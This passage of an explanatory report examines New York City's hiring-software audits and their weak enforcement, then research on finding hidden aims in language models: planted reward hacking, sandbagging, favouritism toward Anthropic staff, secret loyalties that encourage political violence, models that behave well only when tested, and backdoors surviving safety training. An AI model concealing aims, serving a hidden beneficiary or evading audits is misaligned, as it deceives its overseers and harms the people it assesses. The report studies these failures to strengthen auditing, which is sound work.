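The 95% of employers for which the students found no audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent later. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if the law covered only 20 of the 391 employers, but 6% if it covered 300.

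Much depends on the employers' judgement. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had complied by stopping its use of these tools for jobs in New York City. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not represent shops, restaurants or warehouses.

Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help the people suing. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, but auditors told the same research group that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that line. The published audits therefore probably make hiring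 software look fairer than it is.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published by early November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. The difference from the earlier finding is smaller than it looks, because each audit contains many ratios and only one had to be low for the audit to count toward the 53%.

In 83% of the audits in the larger collection, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose half of the men and 45 of 100 women go forward, so that the women's ratio is 0.90, but another 25 applicants did not state their sex. If all 25 were women and none went forward, the women's selection rate would be 45/125, or 36%, and their ratio would be 0.72. If all 25 were women and all went forward, the ratio would be 1.12. Gerchick and colleagues made similar calculations for the audits that reported how many applicants had missing data, and found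 that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They consider it unlikely that all of these applicants belonged to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

Some audits used little real hiring data. The rules let auditors use "test data" when there are too few real records, and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. The rules also let auditors combine records from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues think audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably included results from the same analyses of one vendor's tools. A JetBlue applicant could not tell how much of the data came from JetBlue.

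### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

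Both reviews covered only companies that had published an audit, so the 17 possible violations came from the more cooperative employers. The reviews left out employers that had published nothing, including any that had wrongly decided the law did not apply to them.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. The department also asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which applicants would find difficult to provide if the employer never mentioned one.

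The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to review audits more thoroughly and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

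Enforcement may be getting tougher. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (WilmerHale, 2026), a law firm's November note to clients, says that the department has more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, and warns businesses to expect more aggressive action. In October the department proposed making companies disclose when they use automated customer service and let customers talk to a person. Levine said that companies "have hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints" (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). The proposal would not change the rules for hiring, but the same concern could lead the department to look for employers that publish no audit, addressing the largest gap in its earlier work.

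### Whether a narrow audit gives false reassurance

The law does not require companies to prove that their hiring software is free of race and sex bias, although news outlets reported such a requirement when the law took effect. A company can benefit from this misunderstanding. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor whose audit had supposedly ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

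An audit of a few ratios can make the whole hiring process look neutral, including choices the auditor never examined. Critics call this audit washing. If an employer cited its audit whenever applicants asked why it required a score of 80, it would be crediting the software with neutrality to avoid explaining its own decision. This is very close to agency laundering as Rubel and colleagues define it.

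Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules also let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick records that would give "stellar results".

The main reply to critics is that an imperfect law is a start. Another interviewee said that later attempts could not improve without a first one. Wright and colleagues are critical of the law but think it makes some employers pause, measure their results and consider whether they need the software. Interviewees described clients who had begun to discuss AI more openly, and one said that a written document helped ordinary staff see that they could have a say in how their company used it. Published audits also gave researchers evidence they could use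 to criticise the audits.

Applicants won't necessarily be treated more fairly if employers stop using the software. Human recruiters can be prejudiced too, and the law does not require employers to publish selection rates for them. An applicant who sees a ratio of 0.85 for the software can't tell whether human recruiters would do better or worse.

Both sides have a point, but the false reassurance comes more from what companies say about their audits than from the published numbers. The city could keep the benefits of publication and reduce the harm by requiring a plain statement beside each result, such as "The auditor compared selection rates but did not examine the employer's cut-off or check whether high scorers do the job well."

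### An audit of authority

A different kind of audit would examine who made each choice, when and why, and who could reverse it. For the care agency, the record might look like this (the dates are invented).

| Choice | Who made it | When | Grounds recorded | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim to keep people out of nursing homes | Minister | January | Government policy | Minister |
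| Use hospital records and an old questionnaire | Project manager | March | The agency already had them | Head of the agency |
| Give 15 points for living alone | Analyst at the software company | April | None | Head of the agency, through the contract |
| Pay applicants with 50 points or more | Finance director | June | Budget of 1,200 a month | Finance director |
| Allow overrides only for wrong facts | Head of operations | June | Equal treatment | Head of operations |
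| Limit appeals to the facts and the addition | Lawyer | July | Faster appeals | Head of the agency |

Dora could see from this table that the finance director had power over the cut-off and her caseworker had none. She could also challenge the lack of a reason for the 15 points.

The auditor would have to check the record against emails, contracts and earlier versions of the software, and interview the people named in it. A form about the humanities grants, for example, could have named Michael McDonald as the decision-maker even though DOGE's staff made the decisions. The auditor should also check whether the people who could reverse a decision had ever done so.

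In the research on New York, the closest proposal to an audit of authority comes from Gerchick and colleagues. They recommend that each published audit explain who reviewed the results and how the organisation makes decisions about algorithmic bias, and list the names and job titles of people to contact. An audit of authority would require the same information about the goal, the cut-off and the other choices that shape a decision even when no bias is found.

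An organisation could blame a junior analyst for a weight that senior managers had approved, so the record should include whoever approved each choice. Staff could also invent good reasons after a complaint, so they should write down their reasons when they make the choice. Even a perfect record could describe a discriminatory system, so auditors would still need the impact ratio.

Under New York City's hiring law, applicants are told which characteristics a tool assesses, but not who chose them. The city also publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its own agencies use. The March 2026 list contained a record number of tools, according to City & State (2026). But agencies report their own tools, so the list depends on their judgement, much as the hiring audits depend on employers' judgement. A list like this can help residents find out which agency to question, but they may still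 need an investigation like the Commonwealth Ombudsman's in Australia to get an adequate answer.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to what Dora needs. When an organisation bases a decision that significantly affects someone on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, the Act gives that person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. However, an amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the right may be of little practical use before then. Even afterwards, an agency might try to satisfy it by telling Dora that the score determined the result and that she was five points short, without telling her who set the cutoff at 50.

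An audit of authority can find only choices that people made knowingly and left a trace of. A language model might have acquired an aim in training that appears in no record. An auditor would have to test the model itself to find it.

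## Tests that look for hidden aims in language models

Suppose Dora's care agency replaced its formula with a language model that reads each application and writes an assessment. Suppose also that the owner of the company that built the model owned nursing homes. If training had taught the model to describe applicants as slightly less able to manage at home than they were, the owner would gain residents. This would not appear in the system prompt, and each assessment would look reasonable on its own.

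In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) use the term "secret loyalty" for a model covertly advancing a particular party's interests while appearing to work normally. Experiments on catching hidden aims use models that researchers deliberately gave such aims. These experiments can measure how often an audit misses a hidden aim, but not whether any commercial product has one.

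### An auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, trained a model to have a hidden objective, then tested whether four teams of auditors could discover it. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing what the developers want. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later project that Marks also worked on.

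Lamerton and Roger report that directly asking the model never revealed its hidden objective under realistic conditions, but tools for inspecting its internal workings could recover it.

The objective in this game did not serve anyone in particular. A secret loyalty is harder to find because the auditor has to identify who benefits as well as the odd behaviour. Auditors did worse in a game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, where they had to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. The models' answers alone were not enough to identify them.

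### An automated investigator

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator so they could repeat the test with different tools. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, one of 14 hidden behaviours, ranging from flattering the user to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models.

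The investigator, a small version of Claude, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| None | The investigator asks questions and sets the model's standing instructions | 35.5% |
| Raw text | The model continues a text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
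| User's side | The model writes what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Started answers | The model has to continue an answer that someone else began | 51.6% |
| Scenario reports | The investigator reads reports of automated tests in risky situations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Software shifts the model's internal signals towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools use a language model's ability to continue any text. A model that has learned to hide something when it answers as an assistant may reveal it when it writes other kinds of text. One of the 56 models, for example, gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When the investigator had it write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff from different companies, and identified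 the favouritism in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions of the model.

These tools worked well only when another AI model wrote a wide variety of prompts for them. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

Other tools examine the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder sorts these numbers into features that researchers can often match to a topic. One model was sceptical of regulation when it discussed specific AI laws. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which identified features related to AI governance and criticism of government. But the investigator succeeded in 15 attempts with raw text or answers started for the model. Overall, tools that examined a model's internals did worse than the best tools that used only its answers.

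This is weaker evidence against reading a model's internals than it seems, because the investigator sometimes had a useful clue and failed to interpret it. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have used the same clue better.

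The success rates also reflect a lenient standard, since the investigator could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. A real auditor who made nine false accusations against a company for every true one would soon lose credibility. Every model in the experiment had something to find, so the results don't show how often the investigator would accuse a harmless one. This matters because honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, so an auditor should not treat a model's confession as proof.

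Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which group a model with a real hidden aim would resemble.

### Loyalty to one person

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could help a small group seize power. They identify three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to an institution's leaders, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Exclusive access makes the other two dangers worse. A forum summary, also called *AI-enabled coups*, gives the example of a chief executive who uses AI to instil loyalties that nobody else can detect.

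The argument is persuasive partly because human subordinates can limit a leader. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order or warn somebody about it, much as most of the B players in the Zurich game chose the fair split when it was up to them. If AI systems did the same work and all obeyed one person, that check would disappear. Other people could at least object to an open loyalty before handing over the work, but they might mistake a secretly loyal system for a neutral tool.

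Lamerton and Roger tested part of this idea by building small models loyal to one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would have helped the politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. They did so in about 70% of new conversations designed to set off the behaviour, compared with at most 2.5% of conversations in which the user did not hold such views and at most 1% of those in which a different politician would have benefited.

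The researchers then audited the models with five methods that relied only on the models' answers, including direct questioning. None of these methods detected the loyalty when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties. Telling the auditor what triggered the behaviour did not help. When the auditor knew which politician to ask about, the highest detection rate was 17%, and most were much lower.

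Even when an automated auditor knew both the politician and the trigger, its results were inconclusive. It saw the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the altered models, but the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before it was altered. An auditor can deal with this by substituting other politicians and checking whether the model treats them differently. In one such test, the medium-sized model showed the behaviour 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% of the time for four others.

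That comparison takes many conversations if the auditor has no suspect. If a model might favour any of 200 people or companies in any of 50 situations, there are 10,000 combinations to test, and at 20 conversations each the total is 200,000. In practice, auditors would start with the most likely beneficiaries, as anyone testing Grok would have started with Musk. They might not test at all for an investor the public has never heard of.

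Checking the training data was more promising. Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted conversations with ordinary ones and had an AI model rate 100 random samples from each mixture for how worrying they were.

| Share of conversations planted | Planted conversations expected in 100 samples | Samples given the worst rating | Of those, planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | about 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | about 6 | 5 | 3 |
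| 3.125% | about 3 | 3 | 1 |

Although the check missed many of the planted conversations, finding one can be enough to start an investigation. But these conversations were unusually easy to recognise because they encouraged political violence. Care assessments that each slightly understated an applicant's abilities would contain nothing so shocking. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a more sophisticated attacker might get past this kind of screening.

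Their experiments show that someone can train a small model to favour one person in narrow circumstances, and that the usual questions may not reveal it. It is still conjecture that someone could give a leading model a broad loyalty that adapts to new situations and survives scrutiny by the developer's own staff. The loyalty in these models was fragile, and a loyalty that rarely takes effect is hard to find but also of little use to the person it favours. It appeared less reliably in the automated auditor's conversations than in ones that resembled the training data, and when planted conversations made up an eighth of the data or less, it appeared in only 3 of 300 automated audits.

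A coup needs several further steps, including governments or armies coming to depend on such models, but a small, consistent slant in ordinary assessments would be enough to make the nursing-home owner money.

### What each kind of access adds

Lamerton and Roger cite an argument by Stephen Casper and colleagues that a rigorous audit requires more than access to a model's answers. The AuditBench results seem to contradict this, since the best tools there did not read the models' internals. But company websites often do not let ordinary customers make a model continue raw text or write the user's side of the conversation, so an auditor would need the company's help even to use these methods.

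The kinds of access also answer different questions.

| Access | What an auditor can find | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | How the model behaves in the situations tested | Behaviour in situations nobody thought to test |
| Internals | Signals of a topic or aim that the answer leaves out | Whether anyone intended it |
| Training data | Examples that may have taught the aim | An effect that no single example makes obvious |
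| Company records | Who added the examples and who approved them | Decisions that nobody wrote down |

Lamerton and Roger did not examine model internals but suggest doing so as the next step. They cite work in which simple measurements of a model's internals detected another kind of planted behaviour. It is not yet clear whether such measurements would also work on a model deliberately trained to evade them.

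Companies have good reason to restrict access to a model's internals and training data, which are among their most valuable secrets and which a careless auditor could leak. Auditors can reduce that risk by working on the company's premises and leaving the data there, so secrecy is a reason to control how they work rather than to limit them to a chat window.

### When a model recognises a test

An audit is useful only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is checking. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well until the test ends, either because someone trained it to or because its training happened to reward doing so.

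Suppose 20 of 1,000 models have a hidden aim, and a test would catch 12 of them if they all behaved as usual. The test then passes 988 models, and 8 of them, or 0.8%, have a hidden aim. Suppose instead that half of the 20 recognise the test and behave well during it. The test catches 6, and 14 of the 994 models that pass, or 1.4%, have a hidden aim. If all 20 recognise it, every model passes and the share is still 2%, the same as before the test. The test report could look equally thorough in all three cases.

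The model that praised only Anthropic's researchers shows that a model's behaviour can depend on who seems to be asking. It was easier to judge because it treated likely evaluators in an obviously different way. A model that was honest with evaluators but slanted its answers to everyone else would be a more serious problem.

Training a model on the tests it has failed may not solve this. Lamerton and Roger cite research by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which planted behaviours survived safety training, and training against the behaviour could hide it instead of removing it. A developer that keeps correcting a model until it passes therefore needs evidence beyond the passing score that the aim is gone.

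Auditors can rely less on artificial tests by examining what a model has done in real use. Dora's agency could give a sample of old applications to experienced assessors who had not seen the model's conclusions. If the model consistently rated applicants as less able to live at home than the assessors did, the agency would have found the slant without questioning the model. This works best where there are many similar decisions and some independent way to judge them. It would help little with a loyalty that affected one important decision a year.

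### Who put the aim there

Even if the agency found a slant towards nursing homes, it would not know that the owner had ordered it. The old assessments used to train the model might have come from a region with little home care, where assessors recommended nursing homes more often. An employee might have added misleading examples to please the owner, as xAI said an employee had done with Grok's instructions about Musk. An outsider might also have planted them, since a small number may be enough. Lamerton and Roger cite research showing that about 250 planted documents gave models of moderate size a simple hidden behaviour.

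The complexity of a behaviour may offer a clue to who trained it into a model. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 1,000 examples to teach a model a fixed response to a fixed phrase, but about 60,000 conversations to teach the loyalty to the politician. An outsider would find it harder to slip in that much material unnoticed, so someone with access to the training process is a more likely suspect. This does not identify the person, and the amount needed may differ for larger models.

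The person who benefits from a model's hidden aim did not necessarily put it there. A supporter could make a model favour a politician who knew nothing about it, and an opponent could do the same to cause a scandal. If auditors publish only the name of the person a model favours, they may repeat the mistake Elish describes and blame whoever is most visible.

To find out who was responsible, an investigator would need records of how the company made the model:

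- the history of the training data, with the source of each file, the person who added it and the date;
- the instructions the company gave to the people or models that graded answers, and earlier versions of those instructions;
- logs of each training run, including who started it and which data it used;
- the approvals for releasing the model, and any warnings that staff raised beforehand.

If the data history showed that the slanted assessments came in an ordinary purchase of old records, the most likely explanation would be carelessness. If it showed that an executive had asked for them after colleagues objected, the investigator could question that executive. As with Fox's spreadsheet in the humanities case, the data history would be most useful together with testimony. It would also be more trustworthy if the people whose actions it recorded could not edit it.

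An honest developer benefits from these records too, because without them it cannot prove that an odd aim was an accident.

### What audits developers now face

Hiring audits in New York City examine how deployers' tools treat applicants. Developers of the most advanced models are also about to face audits, under a voluntary agreement with the White House and an Illinois law.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". In December the companies agreed on dates.

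| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an internal team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

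Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet its own December deadline by signing a contract.

The published commitments do not mention hidden loyalties. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should monitor "the alignment of models around critical areas" so that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could interpret alignment broadly enough to cover secret loyalties. But alignment often means that a model does what its developer intends, and a model that secretly served the developer's chief executive might pass that test. The independent board committee could be more useful here than the internal team, which presumably answers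 to the same executive.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, sets binding audit rules for companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the similar laws in California and New York do not require such audits.

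The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, though the company may require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Whether those materials include training data or a model's internals will depend largely on what the auditor has to check. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the audits measure companies against their own standards. If a company's framework does not promise to look for secret loyalties, its auditor may have no reason to ask for the materials needed to find them.

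The law does not name hidden loyalties, and its definition of catastrophic risk would exclude most of them. The definition covers only the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as helping make certain weapons or evading the control of its developer or user. A secret loyalty that helped start a violent coup might qualify, because the model would be evading its users' control, but thousands of slightly slanted care assessments would not, because the harm would not come from a single incident.

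The closest provision requires the framework to describe how the company protects unreleased models from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This could help catch an employee who secretly altered a model. It is less likely to catch an owner who ordered the alteration, because the company could regard it as authorised. The law also counts some deception by a model as a reportable incident, but only when the model deceives its developer.

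Two other parts of the law could help indirectly. From January 2027, large developers must tell the state who ultimately owns them, which could give an auditor names to test. The law also protects employees responsible for handling safety incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who had seen an executive request a hidden loyalty could greatly reduce the testing an auditor needs to do, but might not be protected if they worked on training data and the loyalty concerned nursing homes.

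Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies have their systems audited for secret loyalties. A company could do this without a new law. If it promised in its framework to test for loyalties that could cause a catastrophe and to record who changed the training data, the Illinois auditor would have to check whether it had done both.
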